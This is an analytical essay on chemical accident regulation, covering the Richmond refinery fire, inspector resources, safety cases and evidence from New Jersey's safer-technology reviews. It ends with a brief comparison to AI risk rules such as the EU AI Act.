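The most plausible account combines the two readings. A stricter duty would probably have helped if it had also put the staff's warnings in the file that inspectors read. Either change alone might not have worked. Safer metals can also fail. A 9-chrome pipe at BP's Cherry Point refinery failed from sulfidation in February 2012, in a spot where vapour collected and nobody took measurements. Chevron could have prevented the Richmond fire without any inherently safer design by measuring one section of pipe again or by shutting down the unit when the pipe began to drip.

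The case also has a selection problem. Investigators looked closely at this analysis because the plant caught fire. They would not have noticed an equally thin analysis at a plant that never had a fire, or a careful one that led to a better pipe. Richmond shows that an analysis can satisfy the rule and miss the hazard, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Why a complete file can replace a safer plant

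Three works on regulation and auditing help to explain how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguish rules by the stage at which they intervene. A regulator can require a firm to use a particular technology, achieve a particular result, or make its own plan. They argue that requiring a plan makes sense when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and results are hard to measure. Both conditions hold for chemical accidents, since no two refineries are alike and disasters are rare. But firms do not bear all the harm they cause, so the approach works only if they have their own reasons to plan well or the regulator can tell a good plan from a bad one. At Richmond, the county could easily see that a plan existed, but judging it required knowledge of corrosion and access to the refinery's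 records.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power describes how auditors, who cannot repeat all the work they are checking, often check the organisation's system for controlling that work instead. The organisation then learns to produce whatever makes the system easy to audit, and a successful audit gives comfort even if nobody has examined the work itself. Similarly, the county's inspectors could not measure every pipe in a 2,900-acre refinery, so they had to rely to some extent on Chevron's procedures. They could still have sampled by following one known hazard from the analysis to the pipe.

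In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of American employers and civil rights law, Lauren Edelman argued that when a law is vague, focuses on procedure and is weakly enforced, organisations respond by creating visible signs of compliance, such as a written policy or a special office, which may or may not change how they treat people. She and her colleagues later found that judges had come to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. The county's approval of Chevron's checklist looks like a small example of the same process, because the answers became an acceptable way to comply once an inspector accepted them.

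In Edelman's account, symbolic measures can later do some good, because staff can use a policy to press for real change. In its 2007 training, Chevron told employees to "always strive to implement inherently safer strategies". Its inspectors and metallurgists seem to have believed in this, but they had little power over the decisions.

### Signs of a paper exercise

These signs come from the Richmond case. Any one of them alone proves little, but several together are a good reason to ask for the underlying records.

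- **The answers describe the present plant.** A search for alternatives should name some, including those the team rejected. If every answer amounts to "we already do this", the team has probably not searched.
- **The answers contain no numbers.** "Conservative", "minimal" and "where applicable" could appear in the file of any refinery. Ask for a thickness, a distance or a date.
- **An answer addresses a different question.** Chevron's reply about wall thickness sounds relevant to corrosion until someone compares it with the prompt.
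- **Nobody on the team knows the main hazard.** Compare the list of participants with the ways in which this type of plant usually fails. Check also whether the people who wrote the hazard analysis reviewed their own work for safer alternatives.
- **The recommendations have no end point.** "Consider evaluating" needs an owner, a deadline and a result that would settle the matter.
- **The file counts a safeguard as effective because it exists.** For an inspection programme, ask where the worst corrosion would be and when someone last measured there.
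- **The company's own experts wrote something different.** Ask for internal technical reports and for refused or postponed maintenance requests from the past ten years. The CSB recommended that Chevron create an auditable process for such refusals.
- **A limit changed shortly before a decision.** Ask who lowered it, on what evidence, and whether the equipment would have passed under the old one.
- **A reported improvement has no stated extent.** "Upgraded the metallurgy" can mean a whole unit or, as in 2007, a single piece of pipe.

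## Reviewing the report: what regulators know and can order

An inspector who suspects that a plant's reasons for refusing a safer alternative are weak still has to show that they are. Suppose a waterworks reports that it cannot use bleach because bleach loses strength in summer and the site has no room for the tanks. To contest this, the inspector has to know how quickly bleach weakens at a given temperature, and that diluting it or ordering smaller deliveries reduces the loss. The inspector also needs an independent price for the tanks and the name of a similar waterworks that has switched to bleach. Someone has to visit the site and look for space. Even with this evidence, the inspector needs the power to reject the report, because otherwise the waterworks can accept the comments and keep using chlorine.

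The operator already has most of this information, while the inspector has to gather it for many different plants. New Jersey officials have an advantage because every covered operator sends its review to the state. They can see when one waterworks has adopted what another calls infeasible, though they cannot overrule the second waterworks.

### Inspectors, pay and time on site

A 2014 regulatory report by U.S. Chemical Safety Board staff compared the agencies that oversaw Chevron's Richmond refinery with Britain's national workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Most of the figures date from 2011 to 2014.

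| Regulator | Inspectors | Sites covered | Yearly pay | Time at a refinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal/OSHA, the state workplace regulator (process safety unit) | 7 | Nearly 1,700 | $101,000 | 150 hours at Richmond in more than six years |
| EPA's region for California and nearby states | 4 full-time, 2 part-time | About 1,100 | $125,000 | 2 to 3 days every three years |
| Contra Costa County | 5 | About 45 | $97,000 | One audit every three years |
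| HSE, onshore | Shared with ordinary workplaces | About 950 | $86,000 to $102,000 for specialists | 80 to 150 days a year |
| HSE, offshore | About 105 | About 300 | $116,000 to $148,000 in the top two grades | Does not apply |

Cal/OSHA had about 240 sites for each inspector, and the county had nine for each of its own. Cal/OSHA's 150 hours at Richmond averaged about three working days a year. In that time it made three planned inspections and issued no citations. In a national refinery campaign from 2007 to 2011, federal inspectors spent about 1,000 hours and found 11 violations per inspection, on average. The refineries they visited may have been worse than Richmond, but longer inspections probably also found more. California did not join the campaign, saying it already had a dedicated unit. The federal government ended the campaign partly because the inspections took so many hours.

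The EPA's regional inspectors had time to examine only one process per visit. At Richmond in 2010 they focused on high-temperature hydrogen attack, a kind of damage that had just caused an explosion that killed seven workers at a refinery in Washington State. That was a reasonable choice, but they could learn little from it about the sulfidation that was thinning Chevron's pipe.

Only one person in Cal/OSHA's unit had a technical degree, while all five county engineers had one and two had worked in refineries. But the county engineers' audits made limited use of this knowledge. They had turned the regulations into a database of questions, and on site they checked written policies, looked at records and interviewed employees chosen at random. This method works well for finding a missing procedure but poorly for finding out whether 9-chrome would be better than carbon steel in a particular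 pipe.

The refinery staff who dealt with inspectors earned $187,630 on average, nearly twice as much as the county's engineers. The CSB's staff considered this gap an important obstacle to recruiting, and the county had failed to fill one post for more than three years. Fees covered most of the county programme's costs, but the engineers' salaries came through the county's general fund, so general budget cuts still reduced their pay. HSE recovered about 40% of its costs, mainly from the nuclear, offshore and chemical industries.

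Pay does not explain everything, though. At the exchange rate the CSB's staff used, HSE's onshore specialists earned no more than most of their Californian counterparts. Industry representatives said these onshore specialists inspected and challenged operators better than HSE's offshore inspectors, who earned more. British refineries may also pay their engineers less, which would narrow the gap between inspectors' and engineers' pay there. But the largest difference in the table is in time spent at the refinery.

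California could have matched the British level of inspection at its refineries with 8 to 15 inspectors, if the British figures are inspector-days. Giving each of the state's 14 refineries 80 to 150 inspector-days would have taken 1,120 to 2,100 days a year. HSE's onshore inspectors spend roughly 70% of their time inspecting, so someone who works 200 days a year can inspect for about 140. At Cal/OSHA's rates, the inspectors' salaries would have totaled up to about $1.5 million a year. That leaves out overheads and all the chemical plants, but it is very little compared with the cost of a refinery fire.

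### Separate powers and knowledge

A regulator's powers can range from reading a report to stopping the process, and at Richmond the agencies with more power did not have more engineers. Cal/OSHA could shut down dangerous equipment, but it had few people qualified to judge a hazard analysis and normally read one only after a complaint or an accident, or as part of a targeted inspection. The county had more expertise for each plant, but it had to go through the district attorney to enforce its safety ordinance, and officials told the CSB's staff that they had never done so.

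The county's engineers instead issued two kinds of request. In an "ensure" item, they told the refinery to correct a breach of the rules. In a "consider" item, they suggested an improvement that the rules did not require. A better metal for the pipe would have been a "consider" item. The engineers admitted that they used these suggestions too little, and their 2011 audit did not mention sulfidation.

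County officials said that Chevron had always cooperated and corrected the violations they found. This may well be true, and an inspector who relies on cooperation can often get changes faster than one who goes to court. But a company can more easily agree to improve its records than to replace a pipe.

An operator can also delay an order's effect by appealing. Under state law at the time, a company did not have to correct a Cal/OSHA violation while its appeal was pending. After the fire, Cal/OSHA ordered Chevron to replace clamps it had put on leaking pipes. Chevron appealed in February 2013, and a year later a member of Congress complained that some clamps would stay in place until late 2014. In Britain, by contrast, an HSE order to stop dangerous offshore work remains in effect during an appeal.

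### From describing safety to demonstrating it

British law requires the operator to persuade the regulator that its safety measures are enough. The operator does this in a document called a safety case, or a safety report if the plant is onshore. In it, the operator identifies the major accidents that could happen and sets out its measures against them.

The requirement grew out of several disasters. After the Flixborough explosion and a 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, European governments agreed on common rules for hazardous plants. Britain's version, from 1984, required operators to describe their safety systems. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations too. In 1999, new onshore regulations required operators to demonstrate that their safety systems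 were adequate.

Requiring companies to demonstrate that their safeguards are adequate, rather than just describe them, matters because a description can be true without showing that a safeguard works. Chevron's hazard analysis listed an effective inspection programme as a safeguard, and the refinery did have an inspection programme. To demonstrate that the programme was adequate, Chevron would have had to show where it expected the worst corrosion and that it had measured there.

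At HSE, specialists in fields such as process safety and human factors each assess part of an onshore report. They then meet to decide whether it has serious deficiencies. If it does, HSE can order improvements by a deadline. It can also prohibit an operation, which it does three or four times a year at onshore sites. An offshore installation may not operate until HSE accepts its safety case. The assessment also guides later inspections, in which HSE checks whether the plant matches the document.

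One lead inspector told the CSB's staff that almost every onshore report fails at the first attempt. This is a single account, and a rejection usually leads to negotiation rather than a plant closure. But an operator that expects a rejection has good reason to include evidence.

Operators usually meet the British ALARP test by following recognised good practice. HSE can ask for more, but it usually compares a plant with the industry norm. If most refineries use hydrofluoric acid, a refinery can probably make a respectable case for using it too.

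### What critics say about safety cases

Some critics, including the American law professor Rena Steinzor, expect safety cases to turn into self-regulation, especially in the United States, where they doubt that governments will pay for good regulators. The CSB's staff largely accepted that safety cases need good regulators. They wrote that without a competent regulator a safety case is "a lifeless document sitting on a shelf", but they also pointed out that the existing American system already left companies to check themselves. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that California would have funded the work, and HSE takes 100 to 300 hours to assess a new offshore safety case.

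Another criticism is that people who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave found an example of the problem in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was "safe anyway", and they missed the hazard that destroyed it. An operator that has run a chlorine store for thirty years without a release could easily make the same mistake.

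HSE's own findings support a further criticism. Between 2004 and 2007, more than ten years after safety cases became compulsory offshore, its inspectors found widespread problems there with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. The CSB's staff replied that HSE then made ageing equipment a priority. This is to HSE's credit, but it found the problems by inspecting equipment, and an agency that only read safety cases could have missed them.

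Accident figures do not settle whether safety cases work. Reported offshore oil and gas leaks fell in Britain, but an earlier study commissioned by HSE warned that other changes in the industry could explain such trends.

### What California changed after 2012

California responded to the Richmond fire with a new rule, money for more process safety staff, and a task force in which ten state agencies met with the EPA and local regulators. Its 2013–14 budget let the state charge refineries a fee to pay for at least 15 new posts in Cal/OSHA's process safety unit, about as many as inspecting the refineries at the British level would have required. A cap on inspectors' salaries remained. In 2016 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called California's actions a model for the rest of the country.

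The CSB's staff had wanted California to adopt a system like Britain's. The board postponed its vote on their report in January 2014, and the recommendation it later pursued no longer mentioned safety cases or required the regulator to accept a report. The board still asked for a thorough review by qualified officials. California's 2017 refinery rule met some of the board's requests but not others.

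| What the board asked for | What California adopted |
|---|---|
| Regulators review each hazard analysis | The refinery keeps the analysis, and regulators may ask for it |
| Regulators must carry out preventive audits and inspections | The refinery audits its own compliance every three years, and regulators may inspect |
| Refineries report safety information to the public | No such duty |
| A study of safer designs with every process change and every recommendation from an accident investigation | A study only for major changes and major incidents |

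The CSB closed the last-mentioned request in 2018, when it decided that California had met the request's overall intent. It closed the others in 2021, accepting that the rule did not do everything it had asked. It called the rule much more robust than the old one and found that existing alternatives generally met the remaining objectives. For example, the state could already choose to inspect refineries, and the public could obtain some safety information.

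Both decisions are reasonable as judgments of the rule's text, but the second is optimistic about how regulators would use it. Cal/OSHA could have inspected Richmond thoroughly before 2012, yet it spent about three days a year there. The board wanted a duty to review because an optional review is easy to postpone when an agency is short of staff. The board also closed its request more than a year before October 2022, the deadline for refineries to finish the first round of studies of their existing processes.

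### Trade secrets and security

Outside experts could supply some of the knowledge a regulator lacks. A retired refinery engineer or a university chemist may know more about a process than anyone at the agency. But to judge whether an alternative is feasible, they need to see details in the analysis that companies legitimately keep secret, such as the performance of a catalyst or the price a supplier has quoted.

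American law mostly lets regulators see trade secrets but not disclose them. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets the EPA demand a company's records but protects trade secrets in them from publication. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to withhold business information. Agencies no longer have to show that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. They can withhold information that a company keeps private, at least if the company gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

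Federal workplace rules offer a better model for handling trade secrets. An employer must give its hazard analysis team any information the team needs, including trade secrets, but may require members to sign a confidentiality agreement. A regulator could give an independent engineer access on the same terms. It could also require a public version of the report in which the operator justifies each deletion. A deleted temperature may be a real secret, but if the operator has deleted its whole reason for rejecting an alternative, the reviewer should ask for a summary that reveals no recipe or price.

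Security is another reason for secrecy. The British government stopped publishing summaries of onshore safety reports after the attacks of September 11, 2001. European rules that took effect in 2015 widened access again. The EPA's 2026 proposal would keep an online tool for finding hazardous plants but remove its map and limit searches to whole counties. Publishing a convenient list of targets carries a real risk, but an explanation of why a waterworks finds bleach too expensive is much less useful to an attacker.

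Many analyses, including those under California's refinery rule, stay secret without any such claim, because nobody has to publish them.

### Whether owners are best placed to decide

In the same proposal, the EPA argues that owners and operators are "in the best position" to decide whether to study or adopt safer technology, because each plant is different. The EPA is mostly right about who knows the plant best, since an inspector who visits for three days won't know a crude unit as well as the people who run it. But a company's knowledge may not reach the people who make its decisions. At Richmond, the planners turned down the metallurgists, who understood the danger to the pipe.

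Even a fully informed owner has no automatic reason to count harm to other people. In the earlier example, switching to bleach would have lost the waterworks money, although the switch was worthwhile once the neighbours' losses were counted. More accurate knowledge of the waterworks' own costs would only make its owner more confident in refusing. Something such as liability, public pressure or a regulator has to make the neighbours' losses matter to the company.

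The EPA does not trust every owner's judgment either, since it plans to use enforcement against plants that have had accidents or have weak prevention programmes. But it would often step in only after an accident. It needs inspectors to find weak programmes earlier, and its inspector general reported in 2009 that more than half of the high-risk plants in the federal programme had never had an on-site inspection or audit. Of the 296 uninspected plants that the EPA itself oversaw, 151 could each affect at least 100,000 people in a worst-case accident. In July 2025 the agency announced that its workforce had fallen from 16,155 to 12,448 since January, although the number of chemical safety inspectors may not have fallen in proportion.

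The EPA's approach has a practical justification, since an agency with few inspectors should probably send them to the worst plants first. But reviewing the studies would not require an enormous staff. The strictest parts of the 2024 duty cover 662 plants, which must renew their studies every five years, so about 132 would be due each year. If each review took 100 to 300 hours, as it does for a new offshore safety case in Britain, and an official worked 1,600 hours a year, the EPA would need about 8 to 25 reviewers. It would need more if many plants had several processes to study.

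The EPA could also use independent auditors. The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after one reportable accident, while the 2026 proposal would require one only after two such accidents within five years. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better if the regulator chose the auditor and the company paid. British and Australian regulators use outside specialists to check critical equipment offshore, in addition to their own inspections.

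## Checking whether the duty changed anything

A regulator can review every report carefully and still not know whether any plant became safer. It can check whether plants removed or reduced a hazard, kept the hazard but added other safety measures, or had fewer accidents. These outcomes don't always occur together. A waterworks that switches to bleach might never have had a release, so its accident count wouldn't fall, while one that only adds detectors might prevent several releases. The regulator also has to ask whether the duty caused the change, since companies improve their plants for other reasons too.

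New Jersey is the best place to test a duty that requires only analysis, because it has collected reports from all its covered plants since 2008. Since then, few plants have reported removing a hazard because of a review, so the claim that such duties achieved little is well supported for hazard removal. It is too strong for safeguards, which many plants have added. Nobody has shown whether accidents became rarer.

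### New Jersey's two sets of results

The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) covers 85 reports that operators submitted after August 2008. The department's 2022 update covers 91 reports from 2016 to mid-2021. Both documents count measures that operators had only scheduled as well as those they had carried out.

| Sector | Reports, 2008–2010 | Plants adopting measures | Measures | Reports, 2016–2021 | Plants adopting measures | Measures |
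|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 41 | 18 (44%) | 77 | 27 | 16 (59%) | 65 |
| Food (ammonia refrigeration) | 14 | 9 (64%) | 35 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 12 |
| Water and wastewater | 13 | 7 (54%) | 15 | 9 | 2 (22%) | 3 |
| Power generation | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 |
| Refineries | 4 | 2 (50%) | 6 | 2 | 1 (50%) | 5 |
| Other | 7 | 4 (57%) | 9 | 34 | 12 (35%) | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 41 (48%) | 143 | 91 | 37 (41%) | 118 |

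(The state's 2010 table gives ten measures for refineries, but its text gives six, and only six fits the total.)

The share of plants adopting something fell a little, from 48% to 41%. The drop came from food plants and waterworks, where the number of adopters fell from 16 of 27 plants to 7 of 25. The apparent rise among chemical plants may only reflect a change in how the state sorted them. Its 2010 chemical category included some wholesalers, while the later "other" category includes warehouses and blending sites and is five times as large as before. With the chemical and "other" categories combined, the share is 46% in both periods.

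In the first period, at least five of the 85 plants removed or reduced a major hazard, or planned to. Two waterworks replaced chlorine with bleach and left the state's programme. A chemical plant stopped storing acetylene, a flammable gas, in bulk and began making it on site. Another planned to make chlorine on site, which would greatly reduce the amount it stored, and a waterworks planned to replace pure ammonia with ammonia dissolved in water.

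In the second period, no plant eliminated a listed substance as a direct result of its review. The state's examples from that period also include no plant that cut its stock of one. But the fall from two eliminations to none could easily be luck. If each plant had the same chance of eliminating its substance as in the first period, 2 in 85, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no eliminations among 91 plants.

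### What kinds of measures plants added

The 2022 update lists 29 changes, if each listed item counts as one. This table sorts them by the EPA's definitions of the four levels.

| Level | Changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 4 | Pumps without seals, removal of unneeded pipes and equipment, replacement of propane forklifts |
| Passive | 5 | Spill containment, corrosion-resistant metal, new reactor vessels |
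| Active | 17 | Leak detectors, alarms, interlocks, water sprays, a scrubber, backup power |
| Procedural | 3 | Pipe labels, a separate storage area for dangerous substances, better emergency communications |

Some of these measures could be classified differently. Counting better metal, more reliable heat exchangers and new vessels as inherently safer would give 8 inherent measures out of 29. Most of the changes would still be add-on safeguards, which New Jersey's broad definition of inherently safer technology allows. None of the four measures in the top row removes the listed substance.

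The examples are not a random sample of the 118 measures, so the true proportions may differ. But the state was arguing that its rule worked, so it would probably have mentioned any plant that had halved its chlorine.

The sorting shows that not all of the 118 measures counted as "inherently safer" made a hazard smaller, though the others may still have been useful. An operator or regulator who cites the total should say how many measures of each kind it includes.

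### Whether the reviews caused the changes

The state views its results favourably because about 40% of these plants still found something worth adopting, even though the programme had already been reducing risks for thirty years. It notes that most of the plants had taken part for many years and were on at least their second or third review. Several plants without new measures said they had already made the available improvements, and many chemical plants had no feasible substitute for the substance they used.

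This is a fair defence, because a plant can give up chlorine only once and normally makes the easiest changes first. The defence is weaker for the waterworks that still used chlorine or ozone, because they had not run out of options. They continued to identify alternatives but reported no plans to adopt them, often because they considered the alternatives less effective or expected them to cause other problems.

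The later figures may also understate what the duty achieved. A waterworks that stops using chlorine can leave the programme, as the first two did, and it then files no more reviews. Any plant that left between 2010 and 2016 would be missing from the second set of reports, which came mainly from plants that had kept their hazards.

According to NJEA, New Jersey's largest teachers' union, nearly 300 water and wastewater plants stopped using chlorine over about a decade. If that is right, these reviews can't have caused most of the switches, since only 13 such plants submitted one in the first period. Many plants may have switched earlier, perhaps to avoid the state's other requirements for plants with large stocks of chlorine. If so, a rule that exempts plants once they remove the hazard may lead more of them to switch than a duty to study alternatives does, but the union's figure is too imprecise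 to establish this.

Industry made the opposite objection, that plants were already doing the work credited to the reviews. "You spend an incredible amount of time documenting considerations you're already making," a spokesman for the American Chemistry Council said in Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008). The state attributes the measures to the reviews, but it relies on the operators' own reports, and an operator can easily list an upgrade it had already planned. Neither of the state's summaries compares New Jersey's plants with similar plants elsewhere that did no reviews, which would be needed to settle the question.

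A count of measures also doesn't show how much risk each one removed. In *Inherently Safer Technology Implementation*, state officials Atay and Komosinsky (2012) considered that question for the first 143 measures, and whether those measures had moved risk to another location.

### Three EPA positions on accident rates

When the EPA repealed the first federal duty in 2019, it argued that similar state laws had not reduced accidents. It compared plants in New Jersey and Massachusetts with plants nationwide from 2008 to 2016. Massachusetts requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic substances, a related but different duty. According to the EPA's later account, accidents fell by 1.7% a year in New Jersey, 3.5% in Massachusetts and 4.1% nationally. The ranking was similar after adjusting for the number of plants. The agency also found no decline in the severity of New Jersey's accidents.

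New Jersey's environmental department raised three objections. The comparison covered every industry, although the federal duty applied to only a few. Inherently safer technology is only one of several ways to prevent accidents, so a flat accident rate doesn't show that it failed. And plants in a state with stricter reporting may report more of the accidents they have.

In 2022 the EPA accepted that its comparison could not support a conclusion. New Jersey had 2 accidents among 86 plants in 2008 and 2 among 80 in 2016. The yearly number varied between 0 and 4 overall, and between 0 and 2 in petroleum and chemical manufacturing, the sectors the agency wanted to regulate. The accident rate was slightly higher in 2016 (2.5%) than in 2008 (2.3%), so the reported decline depends on a trend line through a few erratic numbers in between.

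The gap between the trends was also tiny in absolute terms. Starting from two accidents a year, a fall of 1.7% a year leads to about 1.7 accidents a year after eight years, and a fall of 4.1% leads to about 1.4. The EPA had based its judgment of New Jersey's programme partly on this difference of about a third of an accident a year.

New Jersey's mix of industries could also give it a higher accident rate than the country as a whole, even if each of its plants were as safe as a similar plant elsewhere. Nationally, 23% of petroleum and coal-product plants and 6% of chemical plants had at least one accident from 2016 to 2020, compared with 3% of all plants. These two sectors account for about 14% of plants in the federal programme but 32% of New Jersey's 2016–2021 reports. Those two shares are only roughly comparable, because the state's list of substances differs from the federal one.

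In its 2026 proposal, EPA changed its policy again but did not return to its 2019 finding. EPA called the data from New Jersey and Contra Costa County limited and said the effect of their rules was difficult to assess. It argued instead that accidents had fallen without a federal duty, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered plants also fell, so accidents per plant dropped 41%, slightly less than the 45% drop in total accidents.

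Late reports may account for part of that drop. *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2022) by the UAW, a union with members in many covered plants, compares the EPA's accident data from two dates. The database listed 123 accidents for 2013 in early 2015 and 164 in August 2021, a third more. The counts for older years changed much less. If the 2023 count also grew by a third, it would reach 108, and the fall since 2014 would be 27% instead of 45%. Earthjustice lists accidents from 2014 to 2023 that companies reported too late for the EPA's analysis.

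Using the later data, the union found no statistically significant change in the national accident rate from 2004 to 2015. Late reporting may therefore explain part of the apparent national decline that the EPA used as its benchmark in 2019. New Jersey's figures would have the same weakness, unless plants there report more promptly.

Even a real decline would not show what a duty to study safer designs could add. The EPA also notes that about 72% of the 662 plants that would have to adopt a measure had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023, and concludes that the duty would burden them without tangible benefit. But the 662 plants had 184 accidents in total, an average of 0.28 each. If all of them were equally dangerous, about 76% would have had no accident in those five years by chance.

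When EPA restored the duty in 2024, it gave the example of the TPC Group's plant in Port Neches, Texas. The plant had no recent reportable accident, so the agency had not made it a priority for inspection. It exploded in 2019, forcing 50,000 people to evacuate and causing $153 million of property damage off site.

### How much ten years of accidents can show

A simple calculation shows how little can be learned from a state's accident record. Suppose the plants under a rule would average one accident a year in total without it, and the rule halves that. Suppose too that accidents happen independently, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events.

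Without the rule, ten years would bring ten accidents on average. By the usual 5% standard, an analyst can claim an improvement only if a count that low or lower would occur less than 5% of the time if the rule had no effect. Five or fewer accidents would occur by chance 6.7% of the time, and four or fewer 2.9% of the time, so the count must be four or lower.

With the rule, the average is five. The chance of seeing four or fewer is then

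P(X ≤ 4) = e⁻⁵ (1 + 5 + 5²/2! + 5³/3! + 5⁴/4!) ≈ 0.44.

If a rule prevented half of all accidents, an analyst would therefore find a statistically significant effect only 44% of the time.

| Accidents a year without the rule | What the rule does | Years of data | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halves them | 9 | 34% |
| 1 | Halves them | 10 | 44% |
| 1 | Halves them | 20 | 79% |
| 1 | Prevents a quarter | 10 | 13% |
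| 0.5 | Halves them | 10 | 29% |
| 2 | Halves them | 10 | 79% |

The first row covers nine years, as the EPA's comparison did. All the rows are generous, because they assume the analyst knows exactly how many accidents would have happened without the rule. If the analyst had to estimate that number from the ten years before the rule, the 44% would fall to about 27%.

A result of "no significant effect" is still evidence against the rule, though weak. In the ten-year example, it occurs 97% of the time if the rule does nothing and 56% of the time if the rule halves accidents. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that the rule does nothing at about 63%. The EPA's 2019 comparison deserved even less weight because of its problems with industries and reporting.

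With so few accidents, a few quiet years after a rule takes effect are also weak evidence that it works. In some places, accident counts can't show a benefit at all. Earthjustice notes that Jefferson County, Kentucky, had gone twenty years without an accident reportable under the federal programme when it adopted a duty to study safer designs for new processes. The count was already zero and could not fall, even though the county's chemical plants had had unreported accidents.

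### Where operators must adopt feasible designs

Contra Costa County and California's refinery rule require operators to adopt feasible safer designs, so their results can't show whether a duty to study alternatives works on its own. If accidents fell there, the duty to adopt safer designs may be the reason.

According to Earthjustice, a 2022 county report documents a decline in the number and severity of accidents after the Industrial Safety Ordinance took effect, and an analysis by a UAW expert found substantial reductions in accidents and harm at California's refineries after the state's rule. Earthjustice gives no figures for either finding, and it and the union both support such rules.

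Contra Costa's safety record is encouraging, but it is hard to attribute to safer designs. The ordinance also brought regular audits and root-cause investigations, and the county had far more engineers per plant than the state regulator. Any of these could have reduced accidents. Richmond had adopted the same requirements about ten years before Chevron's pipe burst there in 2012, but they did not prevent that accident, the county's best-known in recent years.

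The ordinance also left out tank terminals until 2024, when the county extended its rules to them. So a 2019 explosion at a terminal in the county, which caused several fires and closed a major highway, is not evidence of how well the earlier duty worked.

California's results are harder to interpret because refineries had until October 2022 to finish their first studies, and the resulting changes can take years longer. A fall in accidents soon after 2017 would therefore have come mostly from something else, such as better maintenance or more inspections. There are also few accidents to count. If the state's 14 refineries matched the national figure for petroleum and coal-product plants, about three would have an accident in five years.

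Earthjustice also points to Europe, where the number of major accidents fell from 30 a year to 25 and then to under 22 between 2012 and 2022. But European law requires operators to demonstrate that they have taken all necessary measures, which is a much broader duty than studying alternatives. The last four years of that period also include the pandemic. Earthjustice adds that the American figure is about six times higher, but it compares Europe's "major accidents" with every accident reportable to the EPA. The two systems use different thresholds, so the ratio doesn't measure relative safety.

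### Data that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the amount of each dangerous substance that a plant holds, recorded every year before and after its reviews. Only about 2 in 80 New Jersey plants have an accident in a typical year, but every plant has a stock of chemicals, so a change in stocks would show up much sooner than a change in accidents. Operators already report the quantities in their federal risk management plans. The analyst should also record deliveries, since a plant with a smaller stock can need more of them.

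The data need to include plants that leave the programme and their reasons for leaving. Otherwise the data will omit the greatest successes, the plants that left because they had removed a hazard. In 2022 the EPA outlined information it might collect from departing plants to help others find safer alternatives. The same information could show whether each plant had removed a hazard or closed.

The analyst also needs a comparison group. New Jersey required reviews at its chemical plants from 2005 and at its other plants from 2008. If the reviews caused plants to reduce their stocks, chemical plants should have started about three years before the others. Similar plants in neighbouring states without the duty would help separate its effect from changes in prices or technology. For California, refineries in Washington State are a possible comparison until the end of 2023, when that state adopted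 its own rule.

Under the 2026 proposal, the EPA would collect more information on safer designs than it has now, including which kinds operators considered, which they adopted and why they rejected others. But the proposal would cover only new processes, about 350 a year according to Earthjustice. A new process has no earlier stock to compare with, so the EPA still could not learn what designers would have chosen without the duty.

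The 2024 rule would produce much better evidence. The 662 plants that have to adopt a measure had a combined total of about 37 accidents a year from 2019 to 2023. If the duty prevented a fifth of such accidents, and the rate would otherwise have stayed the same, five years of data would be enough to detect the effect nearly nine times in ten.

A simple before-and-after comparison would still be misleading, because accidents at these plants were already falling. Some plants are also on the list because they recently had an accident. Plants chosen after unusually bad luck would probably have fewer accidents afterwards even if they changed nothing.

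The rule's one-mile limit allows a fairer test. Plants just within a mile of another petroleum or chemical site have to adopt a measure, while those just beyond it only have to study alternatives. The two groups should otherwise be similar, once plants that must adopt a measure for another reason are excluded. If plants inside the limit reduced their hazards more, the duty to adopt would be the likely cause. If the EPA finalises its proposal before May 2027, neither group will have to study or adopt anything, and the agency will lose the chance to compare them.

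## Finding the same clauses in AI rules

Five questions are enough to compare an AI rule with the chemical ones.

- What must the company or agency study: only the risks of the system it has chosen, or alternatives to that system as well?
- What does it have to compare the system with?
- Which words limit the duty, such as "feasible", "appropriate" or "acceptable"?
- Who reviews the study?
- What can the reviewer order?

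Suppose a welfare office wants a large AI model to screen applications for benefits. The office could add a safeguard, such as a caseworker who checks every refusal. It could also remove part of the hazard by using a simple program that only flags missing documents, or by leaving the job to caseworkers. Companies that develop the most capable models have similar choices. A developer can filter a model's answers about dangerous viruses, or it can reduce the hazard itself by keeping information about those viruses out of the training data or releasing a less capable model. The parallel with chemistry is imperfect because capability is what the developer sells, so giving some of it up is closer to a refinery making less gasoline than to a refinery changing the acid it uses.

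The AI rules described here require a study of the chosen system's risks, and some also require safeguards. None requires anyone to search for safer alternatives and explain why they were rejected. EU law comes closest, with a clause that puts design ahead of safeguards.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and probably the welfare office's model. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in products.

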